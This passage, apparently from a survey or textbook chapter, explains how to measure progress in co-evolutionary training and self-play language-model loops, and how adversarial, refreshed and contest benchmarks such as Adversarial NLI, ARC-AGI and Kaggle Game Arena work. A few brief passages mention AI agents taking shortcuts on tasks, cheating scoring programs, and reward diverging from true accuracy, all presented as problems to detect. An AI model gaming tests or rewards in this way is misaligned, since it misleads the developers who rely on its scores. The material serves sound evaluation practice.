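Cliff and Miller's 1995 method, called "current individual versus ancestral opponents" (CIAO), fills in half of such a matrix. The experimenter saves each side's champion (its best player) from every generation. After the run, each of A's champions plays B's champions from the same generation and every earlier one. Shading the cells by result should give a smooth gradient if A has made steady progress and diagonal bands if the two sides have cycled regularly.

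The master tournament fills in the whole matrix by also playing champions against opponents from later generations. Nolfi and Floreano used it to study simulated robots in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*. With 100 generations, it takes 10,000 pairings, compared with 5,050 for one side's CIAO plot. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon used roughly every tenth champion, which reduced the pairings for a 500-generation run from 250,000 to 2,500. The smaller matrix still shows long trends but could miss a short cycle between samples.

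Real results are rarely as clear as the two examples. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 CIAO plots in earlier publications. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. In experiments with rock-paper-scissors, Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random drift can produce the tartan pattern, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling.

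An experimenter therefore also has to look at what the players are doing. In their simplest experiment, Cartlidge and Bullock marked every generation in which one side's champion mostly played paper or the other's mostly played rock. The marks revealed a cycle repeating about every 40 generations.

*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2011) used a dominance tournament for robot duels, which needs fewer matches. The first champion starts a list, and a later champion joins only if it beats everyone already on the list. If progress is steady, each new champion joins. In rock-paper-scissors, paper joins after rock, but scissors can't join because it loses to rock. The list then stops growing, since no move beats both rock and paper.

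Stanley and Miikkulainen used 288 games with varied starting conditions for each comparison, to make luck or a favorable position less likely to determine the winner. The list is easy to read, but Miconi and Channon point out that it discards a lot of information. An old player that never made the list may still beat the newest one on it.

### Better than ancestors, better than outsiders, better at the task

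All three methods use players from a single run. They can show that a player has become better than its ancestors, which researchers call historical progress. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) distinguish this from global progress, which means doing better against all possible opponents. Since it's impossible to test against every opponent, they estimate global progress using champions from separate runs. A developer also has to ask whether either kind of progress makes the system better at its intended task.

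Nolfi and Floreano's robots show how the first two can diverge. Predators and prey moved around a small walled arena. The predators had a camera, while the prey could move twice as fast but sense only objects within a few centimeters. Each robot's score came from contests against the best opponents of the previous ten generations.

Both sides soon began to return to earlier strategies. Predators that chased could catch prey that stayed still near a wall, so the prey began to move quickly around the arena. The predators then did better by waiting for the prey to come close, and the prey escaped these predators by staying still again. In the best of ten runs, the prey adopted the fast strategy in generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. Averaged over all ten runs, performance in the master tournament did not improve.

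Nolfi and Floreano then chose opponents at random from all previous generations, a method called a hall of fame. Performance in the master tournament rose steadily. These robots also did somewhat better against robots trained without a hall of fame, but the difference was smaller than one would expect from the tournament results.

The result changed when the prey had a camera too. Robots improved even without a hall of fame, and those trained with one improved more in their own master tournament. But when the two groups met, the robots trained without a hall of fame tended to win. This is only weak evidence against keeping old opponents, because results varied a lot between runs and one comparison went the other way. It does show that robots can do better against their own ancestors but worse against outsiders. One possible reason is that current opponents make up a smaller share of training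 as the hall of fame grows.

Miconi and Channon found a similar gap among simulated creatures built from blocks, which competed to stay closest to a cube. In one run, several champions beat all 50 opposing champions they met. The researchers then added champions from another run, for a total of 150 opponents. Two of the undefeated creatures still beat almost everyone, while others won far fewer matches, a difference that no analysis of the original run could have revealed.

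Tests against opponents outside the training set can also become part of training. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) trained robots against 10 opponents at a time, then ranked them against all 80 and discarded those that had improved only against the 10. After 150,000 generations, their predators scored about 0.25 against current prey and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Ordinary co-evolution showed no clear historical or global progress over the same number of generations. Once results against the other 70 opponents affect which robots are kept, those opponents are no longer an independent test. Simione and Nolfi therefore also compared their robots with robots from the other training methods.

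Nolfi and Pagliuca later compared this approach with three methods based on archives. In contests among champions from all four methods, predators trained with this approach averaged 0.572, compared with 0.282 for those trained with a simple hall of fame. Yet one of its generally strong predators spun harmlessly in place whenever a particular prey moved back and forth. A set of outsiders can reveal only the weaknesses they happen to exploit. KataGo's weakness to the ring attack, for example, emerged only after researchers trained an opponent to find weaknesses.

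A model that can beat opponents it never trained against may still be no better at the real task. For example, playing hide-and-seek did not help OpenAI's agents learn a separate shelter-building task.

### A monitoring plan for language models

A developer can make a similar matrix for a language model by saving 200 accepted tasks from each round, checking their answers outside the loop, and running every saved solver on every set. Ten rounds would require 20,000 attempts. The same judge has to score every attempt, because a more lenient judge could make later solvers look better.

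This matrix shows only whether the solver has improved on the loop's own tasks. Before training starts, the developer should also set up these checks:

1. Set aside a test of the task the model is for, and never use it to train the model, choose settings or decide when to stop. With 1,000 questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about three points.
2. For each skill the loop trains directly, keep a separate narrow test, or probe, and report its score beside the broad average.
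3. In each round, ask people or an unrelated judge to compare 200 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. Each pair should contain one answer from the current solver and one from the same early version. If the two solvers are equally good, the current one will usually win between 43% and 57% of the comparisons. Including some old pairs every time will show whether the graders' standards have changed.
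4. Compare the reward the solver earns with its true accuracy on the same tasks. If the tasks have no right answers, measure how often the loop's judge agrees with the outside graders.
5. Sort the generated tasks into groups by meaning, since counts based on wording missed most of the loss of variety in R-Zero. If $p_k$ is the share of tasks in group $k$, the effective number of groups is
$$\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$
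Ten equally common groups give a value of 10. If one group contains 91% of the tasks and the other nine contain 1% each, the value is only 1.2, although a simple count would still be ten.

A rising share of suitable tasks can mean that the solver is getting worse. In the leak-rate experiments by Pu and colleagues, the share of proposed tasks of suitable difficulty rose only in runs where training had already collapsed, because more of the tasks were hard for the weakened solver.

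### How a broad average hides a collapse

Suppose a benchmark averages ten skills with equal weight. If one score falls from 0.65 to zero and the other nine each rise by 0.08, the average goes up by 0.007. A developer who follows only the average will see a small improvement while the model loses a skill entirely.

Similarly, in Pu and colleagues' run with a 40% leak rate, the solver's accuracy on the skill it was practicing fell to 0.004, while its score on the broader test was 0.329, still slightly above its starting level.

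Comparing the broad score with that of a healthy run would have revealed the problem. With a strict gate, the solver scored 0.619 on the same test, almost twice as high. Comparing a model only with its starting point can make a failed run look like a slow one. The narrow probe is still useful, because a control run takes a lot of compute and does not show which skill the model has lost.

### The best checkpoint flatters a method

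Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and often report the score of the best one. Suppose a model's true score stays at 50%, but each measurement varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points. If the errors are independent, the best of ten checkpoints will score about 53% on average, and the best of 20 almost 54%. Developers who test a method at more checkpoints will therefore report a higher score, even if the method is no better.

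Reporting only the best checkpoint can also hide a collapse. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) gives an example from world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond. In one run, the smoothed reward peaked at +99.0 but averaged −31.9 over the last ten measurements. A run with the same random seed on a different graphics card peaked at +168.0 and ended at +157.6. Of eight runs with identical code and different seeds, five collapsed. The error on validation data kept falling during the collapses, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error would not have been a reliable safeguard.

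A fair report gives both the final and the best score for several runs. If the developer wants to release the best checkpoint, they should select it using one set of questions and measure it using another. The competing method should get the same number of checkpoints and the same rule for choosing among them.

### Baselines with equal compute

A co-evolving loop uses a lot of compute outside its training steps. In every round of R-Zero, the solver wrote 80,000 answers just to determine which of 8,000 questions to keep. An equal-compute comparison has to count that compute, along with rejected tasks, calls to the judge and any training of the generator or judge. Nolfi and Pagliuca gave each of their four methods 75 billion simulation steps, including those used to test robots against extra opponents.

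The baseline should also be strong. In their theorem-proving experiments, Bailey and colleagues tuned the learning rate of three ordinary reinforcement-learning methods and compared self-play with the best of them. The weakest of the three quickly lost variety in its outputs, so using it as the only baseline would have exaggerated the benefit of self-play. They also compared self-play with sampling many proofs in parallel, since extra attempts alone can solve more problems.

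Bailey and colleagues measured compute by the number of outputs the models generated. That number is easy to match between methods, but a short output counts the same as a long one. Processor time is a better measure when output lengths differ a lot. To find out whether co-evolution itself helps, a developer also needs to compare the full method with a version that uses the same total compute but freezes the generator, or the judge if the full method trains one.

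### What a fitted ceiling can show

Two methods may still be improving when the compute runs out. Bailey and colleagues therefore fitted this curve to the share of theorems that each method had proved so far:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the number of outputs generated, $R_0$ is the starting share and $A$ is the ceiling. The curve is halfway from $R_0$ to $A$ when $C = C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ determines how quickly it approaches the ceiling. If $R_0$ is 40%, $A$ is 67% and $B$ is 1, the curve reaches 53.5% at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 64.5% after ten times as many outputs. A method can therefore remain well below its fitted ceiling for a long time.

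The fit uses the whole training curve except the first 100,000 outputs, when progress was unusually fast. It can therefore help show whether one method is only faster or is likely to end up ahead. But nobody can observe the true ceiling, and a different formula might give a different estimate. Bailey and colleagues found that their fits stayed stable when they removed up to 30% of the data from the end of training. They treat differences of less than 1.1% with caution, and the guide that scored the generator's theorems raised the estimated ceiling by only a little more than that.

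A fitted ceiling also can't be used to predict a collapse, because the fitted curve always rises toward $A$. The data couldn't show one either, because a theorem stayed in the total even if the solver later forgot how to prove it. Bailey and colleagues checked for forgetting separately by counting how many of the original theorems the current solver could prove within eight attempts, and that number rose steadily.

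## Benchmarks that change with the models they test

To keep a benchmark from wearing out, people, programs or rival models can search for tasks that the current models fail.

### People who write questions to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues hired people to write examples that a model would get wrong. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and tried to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. The writer saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. At least two other people checked each statement that fooled the model. After each round, the researchers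 trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and the writers tried to fool that model in the next round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with more training |
| Statements that seemed to fool it | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Statements that fooled it and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

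Round 3 used more varied passages, and the confirmed error rate on its Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%. The second and third rows of the table show that the check was necessary, because it failed to confirm 38% of the apparent errors in round 1 and about half in rounds 2 and 3. As a model improves, its disagreements with the answer key are more likely to come from errors in the key.

The main objection to this kind of test is that it may reflect one model's quirks. BERT scored 0% on the round 1 test because the test contained only statements that BERT had misjudged. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 47.6%. RoBERTa was the stronger model, but this selection exaggerated its lead.

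This selection can even reverse a ranking. Training on the round 1 examples raised RoBERTa's score on the round 1 test from 54.0% to 68.7%. The same training lowered its score on the round 2 test from 24.2% to 19.3%, probably because the writers had chosen those statements to fool the retrained model. But different models shared some weaknesses. The writers did not target BERT in rounds 2 and 3, yet it scored about 29% on both tests, below the 33% expected from guessing.

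*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this method into a web platform for four language tasks. In the hate speech task, four rounds of attack and retraining produced a model that scored 94% on a separate diagnostic test, so the gains extended beyond the writers' own examples. But the method is expensive. An *Adversarial NLI* example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for an example in earlier, ordinary collections, and the cost rises as models become harder to fool.

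Writers may also focus so much on the latest weakness that older ones return unnoticed. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend testing each model on every past round and on a good fixed test. They also warn that examples written to fool models can differ from what people ordinarily write. In one study they cite, models trained only on questions written to fool them got worse at ordinary questions.

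### Three versions of ARC-AGI

People can also change the kind of task instead of only writing harder examples. The ARC Prize Foundation has done this twice with its ARC-AGI tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks, and one in 2024 reached 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30. The winning competition score rose from 24% that year to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

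The foundation believes some of the progress on these two versions came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC number code for colors, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it does not show how much that material raised its score.

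ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The 110 private games are designed to differ from the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public games helps less. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

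If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total. A model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. The best model at launch scored 0.5%.

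Scores rose quickly over the next eight months, but they depended heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called a provider adapter, uses the developer's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
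| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for that model, 99.9% and 62.7%. News reports often compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different setups. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from keeping its reasoning and condensing its history.

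The standard setup compares models under the same conditions, and the leading models' scores still differ on it. The adapter shows what a customer could achieve with the developer's tools, but scores with it are now too close to 100% to help much in ranking models. Cheaper systems have caught up too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics card. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and focus it on inventing new ideas.

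### Programs that search for difficult tasks

ARC-AGI-3 required an in-house game studio and about 500 human testers. A language model can write candidate tasks much faster, and a program can then keep the ones that best serve the test's purpose.

*AutoBencher* (2024) searches for sets of questions that are difficult, spread models' scores far apart, and rank models differently from existing benchmarks. The model that proposes topics is given other models' accuracy on earlier topics, so it can look for weak areas. Compared with sets made by people, these sets were 22% more difficult, and their rankings had a 27% lower correlation with those of existing benchmarks. The gaps between models' scores were only 1% wider on average.

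Difficulty and separation are therefore different goals. If three models score 10%, 11% and 12%, the test is hard but barely distinguishes them. Scores of 30%, 50% and 70% separate them much more clearly. An unusual ranking isn't necessarily a good sign either, because random answer keys would also produce one. Human reviewers checked AutoBencher's questions for correctness and importance. In the paper's experiments, the method still beat human-made question sets without feedback about earlier topics, so much of its advantage came from generating many candidates and keeping the best.

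*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses a similar search to map what a model can do. One model invents varied tasks to test a second model, which may be a copy of itself. The search found thousands of abilities as well as surprising failures, and the automatic scores agreed closely with people's judgments in large surveys. The method is useful for finding a model's failures before release, but less suitable for ranking models, since each may face different tasks.

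Several systems from 2026 revise tasks after models attempt them. *AutoSciBench* (2026) gives scientific tasks to AI agents, looks for shortcuts in their attempts, and rewrites the tasks to close them. Average accuracy on its tasks was lower than on tasks selected by people, by 22.4 percentage points in computational biology and 25.5 in materials science, and its tasks received higher quality ratings. *BenchEvolver* (2026) makes existing programming problems harder. The paper uses this method to build LiveCodeBench-Plus, which separates the leading models better than the original LiveCodeBench. It also reports that the new problems could help train the family of models that wrote them. However, a problem used for training is no longer a fair test.

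A search for tasks that models fail will also find faulty tasks. Suppose 2% of candidates have a wrong answer key, and a model fails all of these. If it also fails 30% of the sound tasks, about 6% of its failures come from faulty ones. If a stronger model fails only 3% of the sound tasks, the share rises to

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.03} \approx 40\%$$

The generator finds fewer real failures because the model is stronger, as in the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, and not because the generator has become worse.

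*MetaBench-Harness* (2026) uses a separate language model to check that each revised task makes sense, tests the intended ability without an easy shortcut, and has a scoring program that resists cheating. One serious fault is enough to reject a task. But a model acting as judge can miss faults or share the task generator's mistakes. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, similarly warns that when one agent writes the tasks, answers and scoring rules in a single session, all three may rest on the same false assumption. Running the code or asking an expert provides a more independent check.

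### Contests between models

A contest between models gets harder as the opponents improve, so it needs no new questions. In *CodeClash* (2025), language models compete as programmers. In each round, every model edits its own code within a limited number of steps. All the competitors' code then runs in the same arena, where the goal might be to eliminate opponents or collect resources. The models can't normally see one another's code, and they remember only what they have written in their own files. The contest tests whether a model can keep improving a project over many rounds, which separate programming problems don't test.

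Kaggle Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle, tests models on familiar games, starting with chess in 2025. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a final ranking based on more than 100 matches between every pair of models, while Chessdom reports that the first text-based chess ranking used at least 40 per pair. OpenAI's o3 won a separate exhibition tournament. The arena later added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies through discussion, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then led all the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Although Google helps run the arena, the rules of the games leave little room for favoritism once the organizers have chosen the games.

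Elo ratings based on few matches are imprecise. If two models are equally strong and never draw, one can easily win anywhere from 35% to 65% of 40 matches, an error of about 110 Elo points in either direction. With 100 matches, the error falls to about 70 points.

Even a precise rating can change when another model joins the pool. Suppose model A beats model B 64% of the time, a gap of 100 Elo points. If the organizers set the average rating to 1,500, A gets 1,550 and B gets 1,450. They then add model C, 400 points weaker than B. To keep the average at 1,500, A's rating must rise to 1,700 and B's to 1,600, although neither model has changed. If all three models later improve equally, their ratings will stay the same. When models beat one another in cycles, adding a few similar models can even change the ranking.

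The organizers can reduce these problems by keeping some fixed opponents, such as old chess programs, in every season and never changing their ratings. These opponents have to be close enough in strength to the current models that both sides win some matches. This is harder in Werewolf because a model's success also depends on its teammates.

### Comparing scores from different versions

TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index shortly before the company rebuilt the index with harder tasks. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the same model at about 57 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, five points higher. Comparing the successor's 62 with the old 61 would suggest a gain of one point instead of five.

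The simplest solution is to run the old models on the new test. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) made this easier by having developers upload their models to the benchmark's platform instead of reporting scores themselves. But developers often keep their best models private and withdraw old ones, so this isn't always possible.

Otherwise, the two versions can share some questions, called anchors. The usual method estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using the Bradley–Terry formula and treating each question as an opponent whose strength is its difficulty.

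Suppose an old model scored 73% on version 1 and a new model scores 73% on version 2. For simplicity, all the questions within each group are equally difficult. Without a link, the new model could be no better than the old one, or it could be much better and facing a much harder test. Adding the same amount to the new model's ability and to the difficulty of version 2 would not change any prediction. The shared questions settle the matter:

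| | Version 1 | Anchors | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | 50% | 27% (estimated) |
| New model | 95% (estimated) | 88% | 73% |

Under the formula, moving from 50% to 88% on the anchors requires a gain of two units of ability. The new model gets the same score on version 2 as the old model did on version 1, so version 2 must be two units harder. The old model would therefore score about 27% on it. With 100 anchors, sampling error alone could plausibly put this estimate anywhere from 15% to 43%. With 400, the range is 20% to 35%.

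Now suppose the anchors leaked into the new model's training data. If the model is no better than the old one but has memorized 76% of the anchors, it will get those right and half of the others, again scoring 88%. The calculation still gives a gain of two units, but the model has not improved and version 2 is no harder than version 1. The error also affects later models that never saw the anchors, because each gets two units of undeserved credit for taking a supposedly harder test.

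A benchmark's operator can look for a leak by writing new questions that match the anchors in subject and difficulty. If a model does much better on the anchors than on the new questions, the anchors are no longer reliable. The operator can also keep several secret groups of anchors and compare the links calculated from each. If only one group has leaked, its link will differ from the others, but if all the groups leaked together, their links may match and still be wrong.

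The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on both versions. RoBERTa's results in *Adversarial NLI* break this assumption, since the same training made the model better on round 1 and worse on round 2. A shared scale for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 would also be doubtful. ARC-AGI-2 uses static puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 also tests exploration, so a model could improve at one without improving at the other.

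### Choosing a fixed, refreshed or adversarial benchmark

1. **Decide what the result is for.** A fixed test is best for following progress over time. A refreshed test is better for ranking current models once the old one has worn out. An adversarial test is best for finding faults before a release. A developer who needs both a trend and a list of faults should run two tests.
2. **Keep the fixed test while it still works.** With 500 questions and scores near 85%, two models usually have to differ by more than four points before the gap means much. If the models of interest are closer than that, or if they do noticeably better on the old questions than on new ones of the same kind, refresh the test.
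3. **Link each refresh to the previous version.** Run several old models on both versions where possible. Otherwise, include a few hundred secret anchors that the current models neither always pass nor always fail. Publish the version number with every score, and don't join the scores into one trend line if the links disagree.
4. **For an adversarial test, attack several unrelated models.** This makes the tasks less dependent on one model's quirks. Have someone outside the search check every task that enters the test. To rank models, use only those that played no part in choosing the tasks.
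5. **Use a contest only if a trusted rule decides the winner.** Keep some fixed opponents from season to season, and play enough matches to measure the gaps that matter.
6. **Fix the setup before testing.** Specify the tools, the memory between steps and the spending limit. If developers may use their own software, report those scores separately, as ARC Prize does.
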